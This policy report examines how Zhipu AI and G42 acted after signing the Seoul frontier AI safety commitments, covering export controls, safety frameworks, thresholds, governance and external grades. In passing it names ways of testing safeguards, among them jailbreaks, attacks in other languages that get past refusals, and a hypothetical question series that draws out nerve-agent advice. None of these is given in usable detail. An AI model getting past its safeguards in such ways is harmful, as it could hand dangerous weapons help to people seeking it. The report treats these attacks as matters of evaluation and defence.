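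Zhipu AI earns most of its money by installing models on customers' own computers. This work brought in 84.5% of its 2024 revenue of RMB312 million (about $43 million), according to its draft prospectus on the Hong Kong stock exchange's website. The company's customers include businesses, public bodies and individuals. A developer may know little about how customers use the models it installs, or how people use the open-weight models they download. This makes it hard for outsiders, and perhaps for Zhipu AI itself, to know who uses its GLM models and for what.

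Zhipu AI raised more than RMB8.36 billion (about $1.2 billion) in eight rounds before it went public. Its private backers include the Chinese technology companies Meituan and Ant Group. OpenAI's June 2025 newsletter *Chinese Progress at the Front* says that a fund belonging to Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, joined a $400 million round. It also puts state-backed investment in Zhipu AI at over $1.4 billion, which is more than the total from all investors that the company reported six months later. OpenAI may have counted money that investors had promised but not yet paid, or purchases of existing shares. The Chinese state is clearly an important backer, but the $1.4 billion figure is unreliable.

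### The rule of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, announced the listing on 15 January 2025. It took effect the next day, when the rule appeared in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal. The rule lists Zhipu AI and nine subsidiaries, with addresses in Beijing, Hangzhou, Nanjing, Shanghai and Shenzhen.

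The committee gave a single reason for all ten, that they advance China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". It named no customer, contract, military unit or product, and it cited no documents. The committee was more specific about Beijing Keyi Hongyuan Optoelectronics, a company added by the same rule. It said the firm was helping to develop lithography equipment, which prints circuits onto chips, for advanced Chinese factories whose products would have military uses.

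The wording fits several different situations in Zhipu AI's case. The company might build systems for the People's Liberation Army, or the army might simply download GLM models, as anyone can. The committee might also have thought that any large advance in Chinese AI eventually helps the Chinese military, in which case its reasoning would apply to every strong Chinese developer. The word "integration" suggests something more than publishing research, but the committee did not say what the company's work was being integrated into.

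BIS did not have to publish its evidence for listing Zhipu. The legal test is whether there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that an organisation has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. American courts use nearly the same language for the suspicion that allows a police officer to stop someone briefly in the street. It requires more than a hunch, but much less than proof. The committee that decides on listings must have facts it can state. Congress also allows BIS to add names without giving notice or inviting comments first.

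The End-User Review Committee consists of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and from the Treasury where appropriate. It adds names to the Entity List by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company on the list even if all the others vote to remove it. This difference is reasonable if wrongly supplying a military is worse than wrongly cutting off a business, but it means a company may remain on the list even if the evidence against it is now weak.

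Foreign policy also affects who is on the list, so a listing is not the same as a court's finding. In the same rule, the committee removed three Indian nuclear and mining organisations, partly to support closer cooperation with India. In BIS's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025), Alan Estevez, who then led the bureau, called the list "a powerful tool that can be used to shape behavior". He presented the additions as consequences for supporting China's military and the removals as incentives for working with the United States.

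The rule contains no allegation of surveillance against Zhipu AI and no mention of police work or human rights, whereas the sanctions on Yitu concerned surveillance. Calling Zhipu AI a surveillance-linked firm therefore requires evidence other than the listing.

### What is known about its government work

OpenAI's newsletter is the most detailed American account of Zhipu AI's government ties since the listing. Besides the investment, it mentions many government procurement contracts, a role in writing China's technical standards for AI, and frequent meetings between the company's leaders and Communist Party officials, including Premier Li Qiang. It also describes a campaign to sell AI systems to governments and state-owned firms in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and Africa, sometimes bundled with Huawei hardware. On Zhipu's alleged military role, OpenAI repeated the Commerce Department's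 reason for the listing and added no evidence of its own.

OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the subject, because it was selling its own "OpenAI for Countries" programme to governments at the time. Quartz's *OpenAI says a Chinese startup is gaining ground in the global AI race* describes the two firms as pursuing many of the same customers. Much of OpenAI's account still fits what Zhipu AI has disclosed about itself, but it seems to exaggerate how far the foreign campaign had got. In the first half of 2025, installing models in Southeast Asia brought Zhipu AI only RMB17.9 million (about $2.5 million), all from a single Malaysian telecoms company.

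In its disclosures to investors, Zhipu described its five largest customers for each year from 2022 to 2024 and for the first half of 2025. Together, these customers brought in between 40% and 62% of its revenue in each period. Most were IT or telecoms companies, and none of the descriptions mentions the armed forces or the police. One of the five in 2022 was a Beijing government agency responsible for science and technology policy, which provided 11% of revenue that year. Zhipu has also built models that help cities monitor bus traffic.

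That counts slightly against the idea that the company depends on military contracts. It is far from conclusive, because several of these customers are systems integrators, which buy software to install for someone else. The table would not show a military user supplied through an integrator, or a smaller contract made directly with the military.

Zhipu AI responded on the day of the announcement with a statement, which Geopolitechs' newsletter post *Zhipu AI* reproduces in full. The company said that it strongly opposed the decision, "which lacks factual basis", and described its Tsinghua origins, its models and its tens of millions of Chinese users. It did not say whether it had military customers. A flat denial that it had any would have been more useful, though the company could hardly rebut details that the US government had not given.

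Geopolitechs also quotes a Chinese blogger who thought the real motive was fear of competition. The rule's general wording is consistent with this, and Zhipu AI was the first Chinese developer of large language models to be listed, before several larger rivals. But fear of competition does not explain why the United States would start with a firm whose annual revenue was about $43 million. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) suggested instead that the company was listed because of its closeness to the Chinese government, which had earlier been an advantage.

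Public evidence shows that Zhipu AI works closely with the Chinese state, but not that it works for the Chinese military, although that is plausible. The listing is itself some evidence of military work, since the officials who voted on it had access to intelligence that outsiders lack. How strong that evidence is depends on how far one trusts a secret judgement made under a low standard of proof.

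### What the listing forbids and what it allows

The licence requirement covers every "item" subject to the US Export Administration Regulations, a term that takes in software and technology as well as goods, according to eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, part of the online code of federal regulations. For most companies in most countries, a licence is necessary only for sensitive products. For Zhipu AI it is necessary even for ordinary ones. BIS considers applications with a presumption of denial, which means that the applicant has to persuade officials to make an exception. (Shipments already on their way on 16 January 2025 had until 18 February to arrive.)

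The restriction follows American goods and know-how around the world, but it runs in one direction only, towards the listed company.

| Transaction | Does the listing require a licence? |
|---|---|
| An American firm sends Zhipu AI a server or a piece of software | Yes |
| A dealer in a third country resells American chips to Zhipu AI | Yes |
| A Chinese supplier sells it equipment with no American content | Usually not, though US rules cover some foreign goods made with American technology |
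| Zhipu AI rents computing power from a cloud company in China | No, according to what the company told investors in December 2025 |
| An American business buys its services or downloads a GLM model | No |
| An investor buys its shares | No, though other US rules restrict investment in Chinese AI |

Zhipu AI continued to earn a little abroad after it was added to the Entity List. In the first half of 2025, it recorded RMB860,000 (about $120,000) from installing models for customers outside mainland China, Hong Kong and Southeast Asia, a category that includes the United States.

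The ten entries in the Federal Register do not carry a "Footnote 4" designation, which brings more foreign-made products under US control. Some accounts overstate the restriction, including Geopolitechs, which reported that Zhipu AI had received the designation.

How far the restriction reaches within the corporate group is less clear. The company told investors in December 2025 that its lawyers considered the unlisted companies in the group free to buy American items, provided they did not pass them to the listed ones. However, Cleary Gottlieb's *US Significantly Expands Export Control Restricted Party Lists to Reach Affiliates* describes a rule BIS had issued that year to extend listings to some affiliates that the list does not name. A supplier therefore has to check who owns an unlisted subsidiary and which version of the rules is in force before shipping to it.

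### Could an American signatory share its safety tests with Zhipu AI?

Paragraph VII of the Seoul commitments asks companies to share with trusted actors what they cannot safely publish. Suppose OpenAI finds a series of questions that gets past a model's safeguards and makes it give usable advice on producing a nerve agent. OpenAI suspects that Zhipu AI's GLM models have the same weakness and wants to warn Zhipu, a fellow signatory.

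The pledge would permit this but not require it, because each company decides whom to trust. US export law is the larger obstacle, and whether it allows this depends on exactly what OpenAI sends.

A warning without technical detail would probably be lawful. The export regulations define "technology" roughly as the information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Zhipu AI would not learn how to build anything from a message that models of this kind tend to fail when a user spreads a dangerous request over many questions.

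OpenAI would need a licence to send Zhipu the test itself, because sending the program that generates the questions and scores the answers would be exporting software. A detailed account of how OpenAI's engineers retrained the model to remove the weakness could well count as technology for developing an AI model. BIS would presumably start by refusing both. OpenAI could not avoid this by passing the files through Britain's AI Security Institute, because the licence requirement also covers re-exports from other countries.

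Publishing the material would solve the legal problem, because the regulations generally do not apply to information that anyone can obtain. But OpenAI would be keeping this material private because terrorists could use it too. The listing therefore obstructs the pledge most when findings are useful to another developer but too dangerous to publish.

Zhipu AI can still send its own test results to American companies, because the listing restricts exports to it, not from it. The British institute could also download an open GLM model, run its own tests and tell Zhipu AI what it found. US export law should not prevent this as long as the institute uses no American software or technology that needs a licence.

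An American company's lawyers might advise against even the lawful warning, because the line between giving a warning and sharing technology is not sharp, export violations carry heavy penalties, and nobody penalises a company for staying silent. MLex predicted in January 2025 that the listing would hurt international cooperation. If it does, the most likely cause seems to be this kind of caution rather than refused licences.

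### Effects on the business

Zhipu AI said in its first statement that the listing would "not materially affect" its business because it controlled all the core technology for its models. Investors had valued the company at more than RMB20 billion (about $2.7 billion) after a fundraising round the year before, according to *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact* (Zhang, 2025), a report for the Chinese financial news service Yicai.

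The draft prospectus repeated the forecast, with the directors expecting no material harm in the near future, assuming that the United States did not expand its export restrictions or list more of the group's companies. They explained that the business "did not rely on" any item subject to US export rules between 2022 and mid-2025. That claim is narrower than it may sound, because the company also told investors that it had bought hardware containing American AI chips in that period, most recently in August 2023. It said that it now rented computing power from cloud companies in China.

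Results for the first half of 2025 are consistent with the forecast. Revenue more than quadrupled from a year earlier, to RMB191 million, although the company's loss nearly doubled to RMB2.36 billion, mainly because of research spending. The company said that no important investor, customer or supplier had left because it was on the Entity List.

Investors evidently did not regard the Entity List as a serious threat to Zhipu. On 8 January 2026 it floated on the Hong Kong stock exchange, the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, according to CAISI. It raised about HK$4.35 billion (roughly $560 million), of which more than HK$2.98 billion came from eleven large "cornerstone" investors, who commit to buying shares in advance, according to Conventus Law, a legal news site. Its market value was $7 billion at the flotation and $65 billion on 17 July 2026, although its 2025 revenue was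 only $105 million.

Zhipu AI's growth does not show that the listing was harmless, since the company might have grown faster without it. A better reason to think the listing had little effect is that Zhipu AI had already lost access to the most important American product, advanced AI chips. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send these chips to any company headquartered in China or to its subsidiaries anywhere, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains. The listing mostly added restrictions on less advanced goods, for which Zhipu AI could find Chinese substitutes.

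The listing may have begun to matter more in January 2026. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips with case-by-case review. Zhipu AI's Entity List entries carry a separate presumption of denial. Unless BIS sets that presumption aside, Chinese rivals that are not on the list may be able to buy chips that Zhipu AI cannot.

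### The November 2026 rule and GLM-5.5

The expansion that the directors had assumed would not happen came in November 2026. Chinese developers had been able to rent time on American chips in data centres in other countries instead of importing them. A new BIS rule requires companies to get a licence before supplying American chips to a data centre outside the United States if it will provide Chinese firms with more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 330 of its newer B200s. The German trade publication KIberblick reports these figures in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), which gives 19 November as the rule's planned publication date.

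A week later Reuters reported that Zhipu AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was late. The company had planned to release it in November. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) puts the model at roughly 3 trillion parameters, more than eight times as many as GLM-4.5, its mid-2025 flagship. Zhipu AI then hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but one of Reuters' sources said the new rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

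News outlets disagree about the cause. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) blames both the rule and new measures by OpenAI and Anthropic against distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) also describes these measures but does not connect them to GLM-5.5. The coverage is weaker evidence than the number of articles suggests, because they draw largely on the same reporting and, as KIberblick notes, all the details come from unnamed insiders.

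A rule due to be published only on 19 November can hardly be the whole reason why such a large model was not ready that month, although data centres may have begun turning Chinese customers away before then. The rule better explains a further delay into 2027, which had not yet happened when Reuters reported it. A delay caused by the rule would also imply that Zhipu AI had come to depend on foreign data centres, directly or through its suppliers. In December 2025, it had told investors that it rented its computing power from Chinese providers.

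The new rule applies to Chinese companies in general, so any delay it causes is not an effect of the Entity List. Zhipu would still be subject to the rule if it were removed from the list. Removal ends only the extra licence requirements that come with a listing and leaves all other export controls in place, according to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2025).

An organisation can in principle be removed from the list. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Lifted for Chinese Entities* describes a case in which BIS removed a Chinese organisation after commitments to improve its compliance with export rules. At the end of 2025 Zhipu AI said it was setting up its own compliance programme with removal in mind, but it had not yet applied.

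## What did G42 do after signing?

G42 published its Frontier AI Safety Framework on 6 February 2025, four days before the Paris summit opened, meeting the deadline it had accepted at Seoul. Eight months later, it published its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), on how the company governs its AI work. The report contains no external audit findings and no results from testing a model for the dangerous capabilities the framework covers.

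METR and SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, helped G42 write the framework. G42 says in the transparency report that this work took place in the months after the summit. Without the pledge, the company would probably have written a framework later or not at all.

### The thresholds

The framework has thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks. A model reaches the biological threshold if it could help someone with only introductory experience of biology develop a weapon, or help design new weapons that would do much more damage. It reaches the cyber threshold if it could automate powerful attacks "in a way that could cause critical damage". These definitions come from METR's comparison of company policies, which reproduces long passages of G42's text.

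The biological threshold is about as specific as those of the leading developers. Anthropic's, for example, refers to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. The cyber threshold is vaguer, because "critical damage" could mean many things. One of Meta's cyber thresholds, by comparison, concerns software flaws that a team of human experts would need a month or more to find.

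G42 has given conflicting accounts of whether the framework also covers autonomous operation. In its press release, G42 said the thresholds would assess "autonomous decision-making risks", and it repeated this in the transparency report. But in its online summary of the framework, G42 lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as "potential future additions", and METR records only the biological and cyber thresholds. G42 therefore seems to have overstated the framework's coverage in the press release. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, G42 has no threshold for models that could automate AI research.

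### What happens when a model reaches a threshold

G42 starts with public and in-house benchmarks that are easy to run and related to the dangerous capability. If its model does worse on the public benchmarks than another company's model that testers have found to be definitely below the threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below it too. Otherwise, if the results cannot rule out the capability, G42's testers study the model in more depth, trying to draw out everything it can do by retraining it, giving it tools and getting past its refusals. They may also test in Arabic or Hindi if G42 built the model for those languages. This is useful because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in another language.

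The results determine which safeguards the model needs. G42 defines four levels of protection against misuse and four levels of security against theft.

| Level | Protection against misuse | Security of the model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing new | Nothing new; G42 may release the model openly |
| 2 | Even a determined user cannot reliably get weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks | Criminals, terrorists and state-sponsored groups are highly unlikely to obtain the weights |
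| 3 | Safeguards withstand sophisticated attempts to get round them | Security withstands concerted attempts at theft with state support |
| 4 | Safeguards withstand concerted attempts to get round them with state support | Security withstands concerted attempts at theft with state support |

If G42 cannot achieve the necessary protection against misuse, it must restrict the model's deployment. For example, if a new model could coach a beginner through making a pathogen and users kept finding ways past its filters, G42 would have to restrict access, but "restrict" might mean withdrawing the model or merely limiting it to approved customers. The rule on security is firmer, requiring G42 to pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot achieve the necessary security.

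Levels 3 and 4 are less developed than the table might suggest. G42 promises to add a more advanced threshold to the framework once a model reaches an existing one, and the new threshold might require level 3. The existing thresholds therefore seem to lead only to level 2, and G42 has yet to decide which capabilities would require levels 3 and 4. It also describes security at those two levels in nearly identical terms.

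### Who checks

The framework gives oversight to a Frontier AI Governance Board with four members: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. The board reviews G42's most capable models, investigates reports that staff have not followed the framework, and takes serious cases to the company's executive leadership committee, which also approves any changes to the framework.

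All four board members hold posts at G42. Aletihad's *G42 publishes its Frontier AI Safety Framework* (2025), a state news agency report, mentions "independent governance mechanisms", but the board is, at most, independent of the teams building the models, so any outside scrutiny would have to come from the audits.

In the press release, G42 promised internal audits and annual external reviews "to ensure compliance", along with a transparency report containing safety insights and risk assessments. But in the passage on external review that METR quotes from the framework, G42 promises only an annual check that the framework itself is adequate, which a reviewer could complete without checking whether G42 follows it.

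### Surveillance, state customers and human rights

G42 does not mention surveillance, government customers or human rights in its summary of the framework or in the passages that METR reproduces, though the summary lists privacy and fairness among the company's principles. In these texts, G42 describes states as possible thieves of a model's weights or as regulators with whom it will cooperate.

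The safeguards are also a poor check on surveillance, because they are meant to keep "bad actors" from misusing a model that G42 has deployed as intended. If a police force bought a model to search seized phones, the police would be the intended user, and the safeguards would not stop them. The Seoul commitments do not address surveillance by intended users either, so G42 did not fall short of the pledge by leaving it out.

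The transparency report is more relevant. It describes a committee that must approve sensitive or high-risk uses of AI before deployment. G42 also says it classifies systems in line with the European Union's AI Act and follows strict requirements on risk assessment, data and human oversight for those used in areas such as law enforcement and migration. G42 can also set conditions of sale that limit how the buyer uses a model.

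If G42 applied these rules strictly to Presight, its subsidiary that sells to police forces, they could restrain surveillance far more than the framework does. Readers cannot tell whether it does so, because the report does not mention Presight or give the number of sensitive uses the committee has approved or refused. Managers can ask for advance permission to depart from the company's responsible AI policy, and G42 does not disclose how often they have received it.

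### How the framework compares with others

The most detailed assessment of G42's framework is the SaferAI study by Stelling and colleagues, first published in December 2025 and revised in March 2026. Its 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process.

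Each criterion has a scale from 0% to 100%. A company gets 0% if its framework does not mention the subject, 10% for barely acknowledging it, 25% for addressing it partially, 50% for a moderate treatment with important gaps, and 75% or more for substantial detail. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher gave the initial scores in each area, and two others checked all the scores for consistency. The overall score is a weighted average.

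| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Meta | Google DeepMind | Median of the twelve companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 24% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 17% | 23% | 22% | 16% |
| Analysing risks | 21% | 28% | 18% | 27% | 21% | 17% |
| Treating risks | 41% | 38% | 24% | 20% | 27% | 21% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 38% | 15% | 12% | 20% |

G42 came third, ahead of much larger developers. All the scores are low, partly because the researchers chose a standard that no AI company yet meets. A company that adopted its rivals' best practice on every criterion would still score only 54%.

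G42 ranks third because of its governance score, which is second only to Anthropic's. Its average for the other three areas is about 20%, behind Meta and Google DeepMind, which both average about 23%. G42 earned its governance score by describing committees and reviews, so the score's significance depends heavily on whether they operate as described.

G42's best score was 90%, for describing how secure a model's weights must be at each level, and this was the highest score any company received on that criterion. It also shared the top score, 50%, for specifying its safeguards against misuse, which it described in detail for levels 1 to 3 but not for level 4. It scored 25% for having outsiders verify those safeguards, because it left this to its own discretion. It scored no more than 25% for its policy on halting development, while four other companies scored 50%.

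There are two main reasons not to read much into the ranking. First, SaferAI helped write the framework it was scoring, which Stelling and colleagues disclose in footnotes, so the scorers may have been unintentionally generous. Second, even a fair scorer could have produced the same result, because the criteria come from an earlier scheme by Siméon Campos of SaferAI and others. G42 got advice from people with a particular idea of what a good framework contains, and its framework was then scored against that idea. However, the researchers published their reasons for every score, so readers can check them, and they gave G42 only 24%.

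METR's comparison offers some support, since G42's framework is one of six that contain all nine elements METR looks for, including thresholds, conditions for halting development and plans for accountability. But METR also helped write G42's framework, and its comparison records only whether each element is present.

The study's more serious limitation is that it scores documents rather than conduct. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a public description of a model and its test results), although its framework committed it to sharing such results. The scores also don't show whether a threshold is set at the right level, since a company could clearly describe one that is too high to catch a dangerous model.

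### What G42 has disclosed since

The transparency report is the main evidence of G42's conduct, and it shows that the company has put staff and procedures in place. By October 2025, 92% of full-time employees had completed basic training on AI risks and the EU's AI Act. G42 had also set up a repository to track each model it develops, starting at the design stage, and a checklist of more than forty questions for AI bought from other companies. Another company runs an anonymous hotline where staff and partners can raise concerns. G42 also requires red-teaming by both people and automated tools.

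Some of this work is useful outside the company. G42 launched a public ranking that scores Arabic-writing models on honesty and harmlessness as well as correctness. Its health company, M42, created another that tests medical models for bias and clinical safety. Both help fill gaps in a field where most testing is in English. Neither measures whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

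Much of the rest was not yet done. G42 wrote that it "will conduct" annual external audits and that it was adding information about responsible AI to its existing model cards. It described its highest oversight body, the Responsible AI Executive Council, as "ready to actively engage", which suggests that the council had not yet done much. The council gets its authority from the chief executive, Peng Xiao, and reports to the board, which Sheikh Tahnoon chairs.

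Under the framework's timetable, G42 was to set up its governance structures in the first six months and expand its red-teaming and monitoring in the next six. The report came out in the eighth month, so some unfinished work was to be expected. The lack of results is harder to excuse. G42 had promised to share risk assessments, but the report describes how the company carries them out without including one. It also does not state how many models G42 has reviewed, or whether a review has ever stopped or changed a project.

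The four-person Governance Board does not appear in the report either. The report instead refers to a Frontier AI Governance and Sensitive Use Case Committee, whose members G42 does not name. The change may be an improvement, since the new committee also considers how customers will use a system. But G42 did not explain it, and the framework has a procedure for making changes. As of December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of published policies, showed updates to the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none to G42's.

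The first annual external review was due by February 2026. That month, according to TechAfrica News (2026), G42 announced an agreement with Credo AI, an American company that sells AI governance software. In an accompanying account of its safety record, G42 listed the framework, the transparency report and a newer Responsible AI Compendium, but no external review. The Credo AI agreement does not replace that review, since its stated purpose is to help other organisations deploy and govern AI.

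G42 also said it intended to update the transparency report every year. A second edition would have been due in October 2026, but none appears to have come out by early December. G42 may have commissioned reviews and kept them private, which the pledge would allow in some circumstances, but outsiders cannot tell whether a review took place unless it is published.

### Has G42 built a frontier model?

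In December 2025, METR placed G42 among the companies that "have not yet trained and deployed frontier models". The Seoul commitments cover only frontier models. The transparency report names no frontier model, but it mentions JAIS, an Arabic language model to which a G42 training programme had contributed 14 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or piece of a word).

If METR is right, the thresholds had probably never constrained G42 by then. The lack of updates to the framework also suggests this, because G42 promised to revise it once a model reached a threshold. Writing the rules early was still sensible, since a company is more likely to accept a strict limit before it has a valuable model to release. But until a model comes close to a threshold, nobody can know whether G42 would obey the limit.

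That could happen while G42 is still well behind the leaders. G42 can skip the in-depth tests only if its model does worse than one that testers have found to be definitely below the threshold, and such models are becoming less useful for comparison as AI improves. METR notes that in February 2025 OpenAI described versions of its deep research system without safeguards as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. If a G42 model were only as capable as that system, G42 could not use the comparison to skip further biological testing. G42 does not disclose in its transparency report whether any of its models has needed the in-depth tests.

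In its framework, G42 also made a promise about biological design tools, which are specialised models that help scientists design molecules such as proteins. It called developing safeguards for these tools over time "critical". The tools are not general-purpose, so the Seoul commitments do not cover them. A company could build a dangerous one without having a frontier language model. G42's transparency report does not mention the tools.

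## What did Zhipu AI do after signing?

At Seoul, Zhipu AI agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. It missed that deadline and had still not published one by 3 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and its index grades nine leading AI companies on their safety practices.

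The company has paid some attention to safety. It answered the institute's questions when four of the nine companies did not, and in August 2026 it held back the weights of its new flagship model so that outside partners could test it first. But it still had not kept the pledge's central promise to tell the public which risks it considers intolerable.

### What the company says about the missing framework

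The Future of Life Institute sent its survey to the nine companies in April 2026, and Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company to reply. The institute asked the Seoul signatories how far they had got with their frameworks. Zhipu AI chose the lowest of four options, "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". The word "yet" was part of the form, so the answer does not commit Zhipu AI to publishing one.

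Zhipu AI gave no reason. It came closest to explaining when asked a different question, whether it had a plan for keeping artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work) safe and controllable. It replied that it had an internal plan but had not published it, because the field was developing quickly and "there are still many uncertainties surrounding the relevant solutions".

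That would be a poor reason not to publish a framework. The pledge allows revisions, and other signatories have made them repeatedly. By the end of April 2026, Google DeepMind's framework was at version 3.1 and Anthropic's was at version 3.2. A first version from Zhipu AI could have been short and openly tentative.

The company also seems to have some of the raw material already. In the survey, it reported having:

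- a written policy of promptly telling regulators if tests show that a model exceeds its threshold for unacceptable risk;
- an emergency plan with a named commander and a round-the-clock duty roster;
- a tested ability to return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within twelve hours;
- contacts at government agencies for urgent communication about particular kinds of risk.

It had also held at least one live emergency drill in the previous year.

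Zhipu AI can follow its notification policy only if it has set thresholds, because the policy is to tell regulators when a model crosses one. Either the company has thresholds and keeps them private, or the policy has little substance. The institute could not verify companies' answers, so the survey does not show which is true. The policy also provides only for telling regulators, not the public. Under the pledge, private disclosure to governments is meant to supplement publication, not replace it.

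The emergency plan is less useful for Zhipu AI than for a company that keeps its models on its own servers, because Zhipu AI cannot roll back copies that people have downloaded or that it has installed on customers' own computers.

Zhipu AI's answers about testing were weaker. It had not commissioned an independent organisation to test its most capable public model for dangerous capabilities before release. Its safety team, the Safety Center, had ten or more technical staff and worked on immediate product safety, such as stopping jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals). The company reported retraining a model to see how dangerous a determined user could make it, but only for deception and acting autonomously, not for biology, chemistry or cyberattacks. That omission matters more for an open-weight developer, because its users can retrain the model themselves.

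### Do Chinese rules do the same job?

The Future of Life Institute notes that voluntary commitments are common in the United States, while Chinese companies deal with safety mainly through regulators. Zhipu AI may therefore have published few voluntary policies partly because of what the authorities expect of companies, rather than because it cares little about safety.

The Chinese rules are also much stricter than anything agreed at Seoul. Providers of generative AI must register their algorithms, assess security before launch, label AI-generated content, remove unlawful material and report it to the authorities. The Seoul pledge has no penalties, while those under the Chinese rules include suspension of the service and fines of up to RMB50 million (about $7 million) or 5% of turnover.

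However, these rules mostly concern dangers other than frontier risks. When the institute compiled its evidence, no binding national rule in China explicitly addressed frontier risks or set out how companies should assess them. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 discusses loss of control and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but it is only guidance. A local law in Shenzhen requires advance assessment of high-risk applications, but it does not apply to the GLM models, which come from Beijing. Zhipu AI could therefore obey every binding rule without deciding when a model would be too dangerous to release.

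The defence is also weaker for Zhipu AI than for a Chinese company that never signed, because Zhipu AI voluntarily promised a public framework. If its executives thought Chinese regulation made one unnecessary, they could have declined to sign, or explained afterwards why they had changed their minds.

The institute's summary of the reviewers' advice is harsher, describing relying entirely on government guidance as "complete passivity" in the face of existential risk (risk to humanity's survival or long-term future). But the same sentence appears in its recommendations to Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, so it is better evidence of the reviewers' view of Chinese developers in general than of anything particular to Zhipu AI.

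### The grades

Zhipu AI's overall grade was D-, down from D in the previous index, published in the winter of 2025. Seven outside experts did the grading, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. They worked from evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. Each expert graded the areas closest to their field and decided how to weight the indicators. The Future of Life Institute then averaged the results.

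| Area | Zhipu AI | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | D- | D- | F | C+ |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |

Zhipu AI ranked fifth of the nine companies, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and ahead of Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. It scored 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 4.3, and Alibaba Cloud scored 0.87, a difference too small to mean anything.

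The fall from D to D- may not mean the company's conduct got worse. Between the two editions, the institute added a reviewer and two indicators, one on safety incidents and one on military use of AI. With so few experts grading each area, a small change in the panel or the evidence could change a company's score by a third of a grade.

The institute based its F for risk assessment on evidence about GLM-5, an earlier model in the same series as GLM-5.2. Zhipu AI said that the version it released was the one it had tested for safety, but it published no details of any tests for biological or chemical risks. Its technical report gave a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds vulnerabilities in real software. The institute did not count this as risk assessment because Zhipu AI had not examined what an attacker might do with that skill.

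The F for governance is based more on missing evidence. The company has no clear public governance structure or whistleblowing channel, but nobody has reported it retaliating against staff who raised concerns. Some reviewers found little to evaluate. The index relies mostly on public information, so it can give a secretive company the same grade as a reckless one. This weakness matters less for judging whether Zhipu AI kept its Seoul promise, because the promise was to publish.

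Zhipu AI had no safety framework but still received a grade above F in that area. Reviewers gave it a little credit for its safety team and for signing general safety commitments, although one reviewer dismissed such commitments as generic. The evidence reviewers received for this area listed a Chinese industry pledge beside Zhipu AI's name, not the Seoul commitments.

The institute judged Zhipu AI more transparent than its Chinese peers. This is fair in one respect, since Zhipu AI answered the survey and Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not. Without its answers, outsiders would know almost nothing about its emergency planning. But its grade for information sharing was no better than Alibaba Cloud's. It did not publish its system prompts (the standing instructions that shape how a model behaves) or a detailed account of how it wants its models to act.

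Two of the information-sharing indicators also measure cooperation with the institute. One is whether a company answered the survey. The other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, associated with the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Peng Zhang, Zhipu AI's chief executive, signed the statement. No other company in the index had a signatory from its corporate leadership.

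Zhang's signature is some evidence that he takes extreme risks seriously, and signing was slightly awkward for the head of an AI company. But it required little of Zhipu AI, because the statement set the company no task or deadline. A framework would have been a harder test of his concern, because the company would have had to say what it would do about its own models.

### The American evaluation of GLM-5.2

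Zhipu AI released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, too late to be included in the index. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated it soon afterwards and concluded that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

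Zhipu AI was therefore about four to six months behind the American companies' public models. It could argue that this gap puts GLM-5.2 outside the pledge's definition of frontier AI, but the argument is not very attractive. Under that reading, the pledge would exempt the developer of the strongest model that anyone can download, yet cover weaker models that were at the frontier when they came out.
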